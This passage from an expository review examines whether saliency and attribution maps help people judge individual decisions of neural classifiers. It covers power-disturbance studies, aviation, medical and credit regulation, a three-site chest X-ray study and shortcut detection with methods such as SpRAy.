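| Median | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5% quantile | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Variance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The mean shows that smoke matters and that the alarms divide their reliance between two sensors, but it matches none of the five individual maps. The 5% quantile is a more cautious summary, keeping only the relevance on which nearly all models agree. With five maps, it is the lowest value for each feature. Here that value is zero for every sensor, although every alarm needs smoke to sound.

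The agreement set lists the features whose relevance exceeds a chosen threshold in a chosen share of the maps. With a threshold of 0.5 and a required share of 60%, the set contains only sensor 1, and with a required share of 80%, it is empty. When models use different features for the same purpose, summaries of individual features can therefore miss something that all the models have in common.

Five networks also provide little statistical certainty. The paper derives an error limit for the mean map, which for N relevance values between 0 and 1, S networks and 95% confidence includes the term

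√( ln(2N/0.05) / (2S) )

For a recording of 640 samples and five networks, the limit is about 1.01, which exceeds the whole range of possible values. With 20 networks it is still 0.50. This is a worst-case limit, so the typical error is probably much smaller, but the formula gives no useful guarantee at this size.

### Maps of power disturbances

The same paper tests these ideas on simulated voltage recordings with 15 classes of disturbance. Because of the simulation, the researchers knew exactly which samples each disturbance affected. They evaluated 7,500 recordings, on which a single network was right 97.7% of the time and an ensemble of five networks 98.1% of the time. They scored each map by comparing the samples the disturbance affected with an equal number of the map's highest-ranked samples. The score is the number of samples in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

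In eight classes, the disturbance filled almost the whole recording, so nearly any map scored about 0.997. The other seven classes are more informative. For occlusion maps, the results were as follows:

| Disturbance | One network | Mean map of five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive transient | 0.005 | 0.104 |
| Interruption | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Notch | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.654 | 0.601 |
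| Sag (drop in voltage) | 0.291 | 0.364 |
| Spike | 0.106 | 0.123 |
| Swell (rise in voltage) | 0.618 | 0.773 |
| Average | 0.257 | 0.299 |

The average rose by 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.049), with increases in all five test sets. The improvement was modest and did not extend to interruptions or oscillatory transients. It also depended on training separate networks, since Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation left the average at about 0.25 and 0.26.

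The share of total relevance that fell inside the true disturbance gave a less favourable result, dropping from 0.173 for one network to 0.147 for the mean of five. The choice of measure also reverses the order of occlusion and LIME. With five networks, occlusion had the best overlap, at 0.30, compared with 0.22 for LIME and 0.20 for Grad-CAM, but LIME placed 41% of its relevance inside the disturbance and occlusion only 15%. Both measures compare the map with the disturbance, not with what the network does, so they test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

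The 60-sample occlusion window only partly explains the low scores on brief events. Every window position that completely hides a brief impulse should lower the model's score by about the same amount, so the map marks nearly 60 positions as equally relevant around an impulse that may last only five samples. Five positions chosen at random from 60 would all miss the impulse about two times in three. Averaging five such maps does not narrow the window.

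A different error may affect interruptions, where the voltage is close to zero. A window that replaces samples with zeros would hardly change the recording there, so the interruption would get little relevance even if the network relied on it completely. The maps of all five networks would share this error because it comes from the zero reference, and averaging can only reduce errors that differ between maps.

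The researchers also distorted the recordings and compared the mean maps before and after. For the seven informative classes, the correlations were:

| Distortion | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Shift by four samples, after realigning the maps | about 0.82 |
| Voltage scaled up or down by 5% | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| Noise at 30 dB | 0.287 |
| Noise at 20 dB | 0.112 |

At 20 dB, the noise has about a tenth of the voltage signal's amplitude. Adding it made the map nearly unrelated to the original and reduced the overlap with the true disturbance by 0.104. Some of this change may reflect a real change in the networks' behavior, because noise can alter their scores and how they respond to the signal. But an operator who sees a map of a noisy recording cannot assume that it resembles the map of the same event without noise. The maps were averaged over five networks, but this did not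 make them robust to noise.

Another test checked whether the spread of the maps predicts a new network's map. For each sample, the researchers took the lowest and highest relevance from four networks and checked whether the fifth network's value fell between them. It did in 60.1% of cases, almost exactly the 60% expected if the networks are interchangeable. The range would have to come from 19 networks to contain a new network's value 90% of the time. Even then, it would only describe maps from the same training procedure and attribution method. Five networks that all compute h would each give x a relevance of 1, with no variance, yet the score would still fall if x increased.

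## The case for explaining individual decisions

A saliency map leaves much about a model unexplained, but it may still help someone decide whether to act on a single output. People have argued this in several fields. In the power industry, neural networks already classify disturbances with more than 98% accuracy on standard tests. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that safety-critical operation also requires calibrated confidence, meaning stated probabilities that match how often the network is right, and explanations that engineers can verify against the known physics of the signal.

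Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME with a medical example, a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor uses the list to decide whether to trust the diagnosis. Shanklin and colleagues also describe a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. For self-driving cars, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) reports that both developers and users want to understand a deployed model's decisions.

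The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, also wants users to be able to use a system's explanation "to assess the appropriateness of the decision / action". It published this guidance in March 2024 for companies seeking approval for systems based on machine learning. EASA lists saliency maps as one possible method for networks that process images, but calls the list illustrative.

These proposals share an argument with four premises:

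1. Good average accuracy does not show that this decision is right, and a single error can be grave.
2. The map shows what this decision rested on.
3. Whether an expert finds those features relevant is evidence of whether the decision is right.
4. A reviewer can see this in time and will act on it.

If all four premises are true, reviewers with maps can stop some wrong decisions that would otherwise go through. How many they stop depends on the last three premises together. Suppose 80% of wrong decisions rest on features that an expert would reject, the map shows this in 80% of those cases, and the reviewer then acts on it 80% of the time. Reviewers would then stop only about half of the wrong decisions, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51.

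The faithfulness tests described earlier address whether a map shows what a decision was based on. Other researchers have tested the last two premises by comparing maps of right and wrong decisions, or by observing how people decide when shown a map.

EASA's guidance limits where the fourth premise can apply. EASA asks designers to plan when the user will receive an explanation, and it sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical. That excludes some of the most serious decisions a pilot makes. A fully autonomous system has no user to read an explanation during operation. EASA also asks designers to ensure that each explanation is valid, but its guidance offers no method for doing so.

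In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. The agency is still developing its rules and invited comments until 12 August on a new issue of the guidance, which also covers systems that work without a human present (EASA, 2026).

### What average accuracy leaves open

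In screening for a rare disease, a model's average accuracy can mislead doctors about individual results. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 X-rays show the disease, and that a model correctly classifies 95% of those and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it flags 95 sick patients and 495 healthy ones, so only 16% of its warnings are right, compared with 99.9% of its all-clears. A doctor who trusts each warning because the model is 95% accurate will be wrong about most of the flagged patients.

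More detailed statistics solve this problem, because the hospital can report how often warnings are right. But such statistics don't help with situations missing from the test data, which may be the most dangerous ones. Wörmann and colleagues consider it infeasible to find real traffic data in which the car is about to hit someone, so they recommend adding simulated scenes.

Inspectors can read the rules of ordinary software and reason about situations that nobody has tested, but a trained classifier has no written rules. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers on this problem, mainly with transport in mind, and found that no method of certifying such systems existed yet. It also points out that an algorithm can do what it was trained to do without doing what its developers intended. Explanations of single decisions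 appeal to engineers partly because they may give some of the insight that engineers used to get from reading the code.

Accuracy can also fall when a classifier moves to a new site. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two American institutions. On new X-rays from those institutions, it scored a patient with pneumonia higher than one without it 93% of the time. On X-rays from a third institution, the figure was 82%. Pedestrian detectors for cars have a similar problem. Hasan and colleagues, whose work Wörmann and colleagues review, tested such detectors on datasets they had not been trained on. The specialised detectors did worse than a carefully trained general object detector, apparently because their training scenes were too uniform.

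Researchers could measure these losses because they had the correct labels. A hospital that has just installed a classifier usually has no such labels for its own patients. The classifier's outputs also have the same form as before, so its errors can go unnoticed.

The fire alarm can fail in the same way. In a kitchen where the fan is usually off, it sounds when the smoke readings add up to more than 0.4. Suppose the owner moves it to a laboratory where the fans always run at full power. Ventilation then subtracts 0.5, so the alarm stays silent until the smoke readings add up to more than 0.9. It would miss a smouldering fire that produced the readings from the earlier silent-alarm example, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1), and the owner could not tell this from its good record in the kitchen.

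A map could expose the fault by showing that ventilation cancels most of the evidence from smoke, even though a laboratory fan has nothing to do with frying onions. A technician who knew the laboratory would see the mistake at once. But someone would have to check the map when the alarm had not sounded. In the screening example, a hospital using maps to catch missed cases would have to review those of 9,410 all-clears to find five errors.

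So the first premise is true, but it doesn't favour maps over any other safeguard. Before anyone looks at a map, the best estimate of the chance of error is the error rate in similar cases. The map improves on this estimate only if reviewers reject wrong decisions more often than right ones. Take 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong:

| Reviewers reject | Errors stopped | Right decisions rejected | Errors among accepted decisions |
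|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of wrong and 10% of right decisions | 2 | 98 | 2.0% |
| 50% of wrong and 10% of right decisions | 10 | 98 | 1.1% |

The reviewers in the first row stopped two errors but achieved nothing overall except extra work. Those in the second row nearly halved the error rate, but they rejected almost ten correct decisions for each error they caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a rejected decision. Sending a scan to a second radiologist adds little work, while overriding a correct warning in a cockpit could be fatal.

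### Alternatives to explaining a black box

Rudin argues that grave decisions should be made with models that people can read, not with black boxes. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a county in Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use. Rudin argues that such results are common when the data consist of meaningful variables, so choosing a readable model often does not reduce accuracy.

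If a model is readable, a reviewer doesn't have to take the second premise on trust, because anyone can check which rule produced a decision and what would have changed it. Questions about relevance can remain, as with the alarm's redundant sensors, but the model's owner can calculate the answer to any question that is stated exactly.

Defenders of attribution maps reply that a single pixel or voltage sample has no meaning on its own, unlike a column in a table, and that interpretable models of such data are rare or less accurate. This is reasonable for photographs, although networks that compare an image with prototypes narrow the accuracy gap. It is weaker for power disturbances, because engineers could compute meaningful quantities, such as the depth and duration of a voltage drop, and give those to a simple model.

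Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that if an explanation were completely faithful, the model would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. Any explanation of a true black box must therefore be unfaithful, or its faithfulness must be unknown. This argument works against a simple model that imitates a complicated one, but not against every map, because a map can be exactly right about a narrow question. For example, occlusion correctly shows how the alarm's score changes when one reading drops to zero, and would do so even if nobody could understand the network.

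Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They separate trust, which is a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on consistent performance without any understanding of the mechanism. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, where they recommend rigorous validation, inside and outside the hospitals that supplied the data, instead of explanations for individual patients. Medicine already works this way with drugs. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades while only partly understanding its mechanism, because trials had shown it was safe and effective.

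Proponents of maps can answer that validation produces only averages, and the first premise concerns the limits of averages. The comparison with drugs slightly supports them, since a doctor who prescribes a drug also watches how the individual patient responds. But validation at the new site would have revealed the laboratory alarm's fault before the first fire, whereas a map could have revealed it only if somebody had looked at the map. A hospital with limited money should therefore test the classifier on its own patients before buying software that draws maps.

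Confidence scores apply to individual decisions. The classifier decides the cases where its confidence is high and refers the rest to a person. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and 12 of those errors are among the 100 decisions with the lowest confidence. Referring those 100 leaves 8 errors in the other 900, or 0.9%. People review only 100 cases, whereas checking saliency maps would require them to review all 1,000.

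This approach can miss errors because a classifier can be confidently wrong, especially at a new site. Using the earlier conversion to probabilities, the laboratory alarm gives the smouldering fire a probability of only 5%, so a rule that refers everything between 10% and 90% would miss this error.

EASA therefore asks that the system indicate how confident it is and monitor whether that confidence stays within a specified level. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the designers have guaranteed its performance. This last check would flag the laboratory alarm on its first day, because a fan that never stops would be unlike anything in the kitchen's log. Users would need training in how to respond to such a warning.

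EASA also allows that a tool may need no special qualification if people check all its outputs fully and independently, but a tool whose outputs go unchecked should meet standards that match the risk. This suggests judging a map by how much checking people do without it. The map can at most direct attention if a radiologist has to read the whole scan anyway, but it has to serve as the entire check if nobody reads the scan.

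Proponents can combine explanations with these other methods. The paper on power disturbances calls for both calibrated confidence and explanations, and Tambon and colleagues list explainability beside robustness, uncertainty and verification. A map can sometimes suggest a reason for doubt, which a confidence score does not give, so maps are a plausible supplement for cases that a classifier refers to a person. This doesn't show that maps can replace validation or monitoring, which don't need an expert to judge each picture.

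### Debugging and incident investigation

An engineer who uses maps to find faults during development needs much less from them than a doctor treating a patient does. The engineer already has the correct labels, so nobody has to judge from the map whether a decision is right. The engineer also has time to look at hundreds of maps, and a misleading one leads only to a wasted experiment. If the maps of scanned documents keep marking printed identification codes, the engineer can cover the codes and measure whether accuracy falls, so the evidence comes from the experiment rather than the map.

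Even severe critics such as Afroogh and colleagues consider explanation tools useful for debugging. They object mainly to trying to explain black boxes to users. Faithfulness still matters in debugging because an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and lead developers to correct the wrong thing, as Shanklin and colleagues point out.

Accident investigators are in a similar position. They know the outcome, don't have to reach a conclusion within seconds, and can run the model again if someone kept the data. EASA asks for recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and the user's interactions with the system. On an aircraft, the recordings should be stored in a memory unit that can survive a crash.

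Investigators also need the exact version of the model. With the model and the recordings, they can compute any map, but it is often better to change an input and run the model again. To find out why the laboratory alarm stayed silent, they can enter the same smoke readings with the fan off, and the alarm sounds. This shows directly that the alarm stayed silent because the fan was on, and it makes clear that the reference is the same readings with the fan off. An official aviation safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, so the natural next step is to try many other changes to the inputs and look for other conditions in which the alarm would fail.

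### Reasons for refusing credit

When a bank refuses someone a loan, they may want to know why, even if the refusal was correct. The explanation has to describe the decision accurately, but it need not show that the decision was right. If it reveals a bad reason, the applicant can contest the decision.

In the United States, lenders have had to give such reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a notice with the "principal reasons" for a refusal. According to the official interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues cite, the notice must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored and may not omit any principal reason. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

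The duty to explain is meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate and to help applicants learn where they fell short or notice an error in their records. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that the duty applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the act and the official interpretation remain in force.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues analyse the procedure, which works as follows:

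1. Group related columns into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Compute each factor's Shapley value for the model's log-odds of default, measured against this profile.
4. Name the factors with the largest values in the notice.

The reference profile determines which shortcomings count. Suppose a lender computes a risk score by adding 0.03 for each percentage point of available credit in use and 0.8 for each missed payment, and subtracting 0.1 for each year of credit history. It refuses anyone with a score above 0.75. An applicant who uses 60% of the available credit, has missed two payments and has a history of three years scores 3.1. The table compares this person with two approved profiles:

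| Factor | Applicant | Strong profile | Contribution | Barely approved profile | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Years of history | 3 | 20 | 1.7 | 5 | 0.2 |

If the lender used the strong profile as the reference, a notice with two reasons would list short history and missed payments. If it used the barely approved profile, the notice would list missed payments and high credit use. Both pairs are correct for their reference, but the second is more useful, because the lender accepts people with only five years of history, and the applicant can reduce credit use much faster than they can add 17 years of history.

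The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable reference profile, built from the 75th percentile of each column. They also discussed other references, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the boundary, because the notice should explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation supports their view, since it compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark.

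The argument is convincing as advice, but the rule doesn't require lenders to follow it. The other official example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and lenders may use other methods. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different reasons, and both might comply with the rule.

Shapley values can also understate how much correcting one factor would change a decision when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high credit use raise the log-odds of default by 4 together, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The Shapley value splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting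 either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, nothing in the notice prompts the applicant to check it.

Measuring the effect of changing one factor at a time would fix this example but miss redundant factors, as with the alarm's smoke sensors. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that lenders who rank reasons by Shapley value still have to justify doing so. A lender could reasonably compute both rankings and check the cases where they differ.

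### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A voltage recording is not normally personal data, so the GDPR gives a grid operator little reason to produce saliency maps, although the paper on power disturbances cites it as requiring interpretable decisions.

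The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the duty in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If an agency invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests of both sides.

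An attribution map alone would probably not meet this standard. A list of relevance values is concise, but most people could not interpret it without knowing the reference, and it does not describe the procedure. It also generally does not answer the question that the Court suggested. For the loan applicant above, a useful answer would be that the lender would have approved the application if it had shown no missed payments and 35% of the available credit in use. The map does not contain the limit of 0.75 or the required changes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, with a neural network, a complete and linear map may not even show whether a change would raise or lower the score. The agency can find the answer by running its model on altered records, and could use a map to choose which alterations to try.

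Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, creates a further right. When an organisation bases a decision with serious effects on the output of certain high-risk systems, the person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A saliency map might help to identify those elements, but it doesn't show the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it or ever did.

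It has become uncertain when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the AI Act took effect six days earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this law postpones sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for high-risk systems in products under Annex I.

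Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on this description it kept its original date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include both the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and the duty to tell people that such a system was involved. A refused applicant could cite Article 86 today, but a lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

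The right in Article 86 also excludes most of the safety-critical systems for which people recommend saliency maps. It covers the systems listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. It does not cover most diagnostic software, which falls under the rules for medical devices in Annex I. Aviation has its own process, in which EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the act.

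## Whether a plausible map indicates a correct decision

Checking individual decisions with maps is useful only if a decision is more likely to be right when an expert finds the marked features relevant. This requires plausible maps to be more common among right decisions than wrong ones.

Plausible and implausible maps can each accompany right and wrong decisions:

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
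|---|---|---|
| Plausible map | A network labels a photograph "horse", and the map marks the horse and its rider | A network confidently reports a disease that the patient does not have, and the map marks the lungs |
| Implausible map | A classifier labels a photograph "horse", and the map marks a source tag in the corner | The same classifier labels a Ferrari "horse" after researchers add the tag to the picture |

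*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the horse and Ferrari examples. The classifier correctly identified horses by using the tag, which indicates horses only in that collection of photographs.

An implausible map doesn't always mean that a correct decision relied on a shortcut. The brain-scan classifier of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues was right on 97.9% of test images, yet the peak of their best map fell inside the tumour on only 43% of tumour images and 24% of glioma images. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and make it swell, so the classifier may have used real signs of disease outside the tumour's outline. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues nevertheless suggest reviewing a case if the map lies far from where a clinician would look. If reviewers used the peak to judge where the map lies, they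 would have to re-examine more than half of the tumour images to catch errors in about 2%. In the study of power disturbances, too, networks that were nearly always right had maps that mostly missed the briefest events.

A map can also highlight the right object when the decision is wrong. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a network misclassifies a tiger shark as a hammerhead, and the map highlights the shark's tail. The paper suggests that users would doubt the label because the map does not cover the whole body, as maps for correctly labelled sharks do. That may be true of users who can compare the maps, but someone who sees only the map for the misclassified shark could reasonably conclude that the network recognised a shark by its tail.

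A shortcut can even look plausible because of its location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) lists chest drains among the shortcuts that medical classifiers have exploited. Doctors insert these tubes to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung, so a classifier can recognise treated patients by the tube. The map then marks the correct side of the chest and the decision is right, but the same classifier may miss a patient with a newly collapsed lung and no drain yet.

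### A test on chest X-rays from three sites

These examples show that all four combinations occur, but not how often. Chapagai and colleagues measured this for chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested both on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They tested the networks on up to 12 findings per image, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. When a network flagged a finding as present, the flag was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site.

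To score plausibility automatically, Chapagai and colleagues defined the anatomical enrichment of a map as

E = ( Σ_{u in R} L(u) / Σ_{u in Ω} L(u) ) / ( |R| / |Ω| )

L(u) is the relevance of pixel u, with negative values set to zero. Ω is the whole image, and R is a chest region that a program outlines around the lungs and heart. E is the share of relevance inside R divided by the share of the image that R occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the relevance, E is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Relevance spread evenly over the image gives E = 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Radiologists' own outlines of the findings lay almost entirely inside R, so a map with a low E highlights the wrong part of the image.

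The competing signal was the network's margin, which is the distance between its probability p and the decision threshold t, measured in log-odds:

m = ln( p/(1 − p) ) − ln( t/(1 − t) )

With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.25. A larger margin means a more confident flag.

To compare the two signals, the study scores each by how often a randomly chosen right flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A score below 0.5 means that wrong flags tend to have higher values. For example, if two right flags have enrichments of 1.6 and 1.4, and two wrong flags have 1.5 and 1.3, the right flag is higher in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75.

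| Site | Convolutional network: enrichment | Convolutional network: margin | Transformer: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 |

The transformer's margin scored 0.660 at NIH and at least 0.646 at the other sites. Confidence was therefore a modest sign of correctness at every site. Enrichment was close to useless except for one network in Hanoi, where the margin still did better.

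A weak signal can still help if it adds information to a stronger one. Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from two measures of confidence, the margin and how little the probability changed when they mirrored the image. They fitted the detector with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then evaluated it on the other half and at the two new sites. Adding enrichment raised the score by at most 0.0048, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. It lowered the score by 0.023 for the convolutional network in Hanoi.

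The convolutional network raised 1,160 flags at Hanoi, of which 56.6% were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%. Each method kept 580 flags, including about 244 false alarms when selecting by margin and 292 when selecting by enrichment. At NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag (64.8% wrong instead of 63.6%).

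### Why the relation reversed

Enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because its relationship to error reversed there. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right. The reversal isn't specific to Grad-CAM, since enrichment moved in the same direction between the two sites when Chapagai and colleagues computed it from LIME and SHAP maps.

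Most of it probably comes from the mix of cases. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.6 and maps for pneumonia always have 1.4, and two hospitals each have 100 flags of each kind. At the first hospital, 40 of the heart flags and 60 of the pneumonia flags are right. At the second, 60 of the heart flags and 40 of the pneumonia flags are right. Enrichment then scores 0.40 at the first hospital and 0.60 at the second, even though it cannot separate right flags from wrong ones within either finding.

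The data resemble this example. When Chapagai and colleagues analyzed each finding separately, the convolutional network's median score for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. For the convolutional network, enrichment did better than chance in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, and the margin did so in 14 of the 20. For the transformer, enrichment did so in none of 23 combinations and the margin in 18 of the 23.

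Refitting the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi gave enrichment a positive weight, but the gain was only 0.009 and could have been due to chance. Local refitting did help with missed findings, where the model wrongly decided that a finding was absent. It raised the score by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Among decisions that a finding was absent, a concentrated map was a warning sign, because it often meant that the evidence had fallen just short of the threshold.

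Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital should use its labelled cases to readjust thresholds instead. With the NIH threshold, the convolutional network detected fewer than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, compared with 42% at NIH. It still ranked patients with the condition above those without it fairly well, so a new threshold could recover many of the missed cases without any maps.

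### Why a false alarm can look right

A confident false positive requires strong evidence for the finding, and Chapagai and colleagues point out that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. For a network with a pooling layer, the map only rearranges the evidence that produced the score, so whatever caused the error also appears on the map.

The same is true of the fire alarm. Somebody fries onions with the fan off, and the readings are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0). The score is 0.9, the alarm sounds, and with a reference of zeros the map is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0). All the relevance is on the smoke sensors, where a fire inspector would want it. A small fire that produced the same readings would have the same map, since a map depends only on the model and the input. The inspector can tell the two cases apart by smelling the onions in the kitchen, but not by looking at the map.

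An expert who looks at a map is better placed than the inspector if the error is visible in the input itself. For example, a radiologist may see that a marked shadow is a rib. But the radiologist learns this from the X-ray, and the map at most showed where to look.

### How far the chest X-ray study reaches

Enrichment is a coarse substitute for an expert's judgement because a map can score as fully plausible even if it marks the left lung when the finding is on the right, or marks a chest drain. A radiologist would notice the first mistake and perhaps the second. The study therefore shows that relevance inside the chest is poor evidence of a correct flag, but not whether a finer judgement would be better evidence. Chapagai and colleagues cite an analysis of the Hanoi images in which Zain and colleagues compared maps with the boxes that radiologists had drawn around each finding. Zain and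 colleagues also concluded that overlap with these boxes should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis.

The maps were often poor by a finer standard. On Stanford images where radiologists had also marked the findings, the peak of the convolutional network's map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' marks. The maps changed almost completely when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer, so insensitivity to the trained model can't explain the result. Grad-CAM was poorly suited to the transformer, but LIME and SHAP also gave results near chance for that network.

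Noisy labels are a more serious concern at NIH, where software extracted the labels from written reports. Some apparent false alarms there are probably real findings that the software missed, which would make wrong flags look more like right ones. But the same noise affects the margin, which still scored 0.646. Panels of radiologists produced the labels at Stanford and Hanoi, and enrichment was no better than chance at Stanford.

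The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether doctors would use the maps well. It tested how informative one property of a map is, and a doctor might use several.

### Finding shortcuts with maps

Maps have a better record at exposing faults that affect many decisions. Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that appeared to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was responding to the facial expressions of the people questioning it and failed when it could not see their faces.

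Lapuschkin and colleagues found their example in a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner, which nobody had reported. A neural network and an older kind of classifier both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The network's LRP map marked the horse and rider, but the older classifier's map concentrated on the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" and left the network's almost unchanged.

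Somebody had to notice the marked corner, and few people have time to look through thousands of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore automated part of the search with a procedure called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and looks for groups with few links between them.
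4. Check the eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces, for a large jump, which indicates clearly separated groups, and give those groups to a person to inspect.

The procedure found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two groups, they highlighted the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other.

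SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, whose maps had looked sensible for horses. For some aeroplanes, the network relied on the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Aeroplane pictures usually have plain blue sky at the edges, which made their padding distinctive. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand and missed the fault. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

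Later work applies the same idea to medicine. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several groups of shortcuts at once in chest X-rays, tissue samples and photographs of skin lesions. One of its two grouping methods assigns each map to a single group, while the other can describe a map as a mixture of patterns, which suits an image that contains both a text label and a drain. Achara and colleagues compute correlations over many maps, rather than inspecting images one by one, to locate regions that may be shortcuts.

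### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

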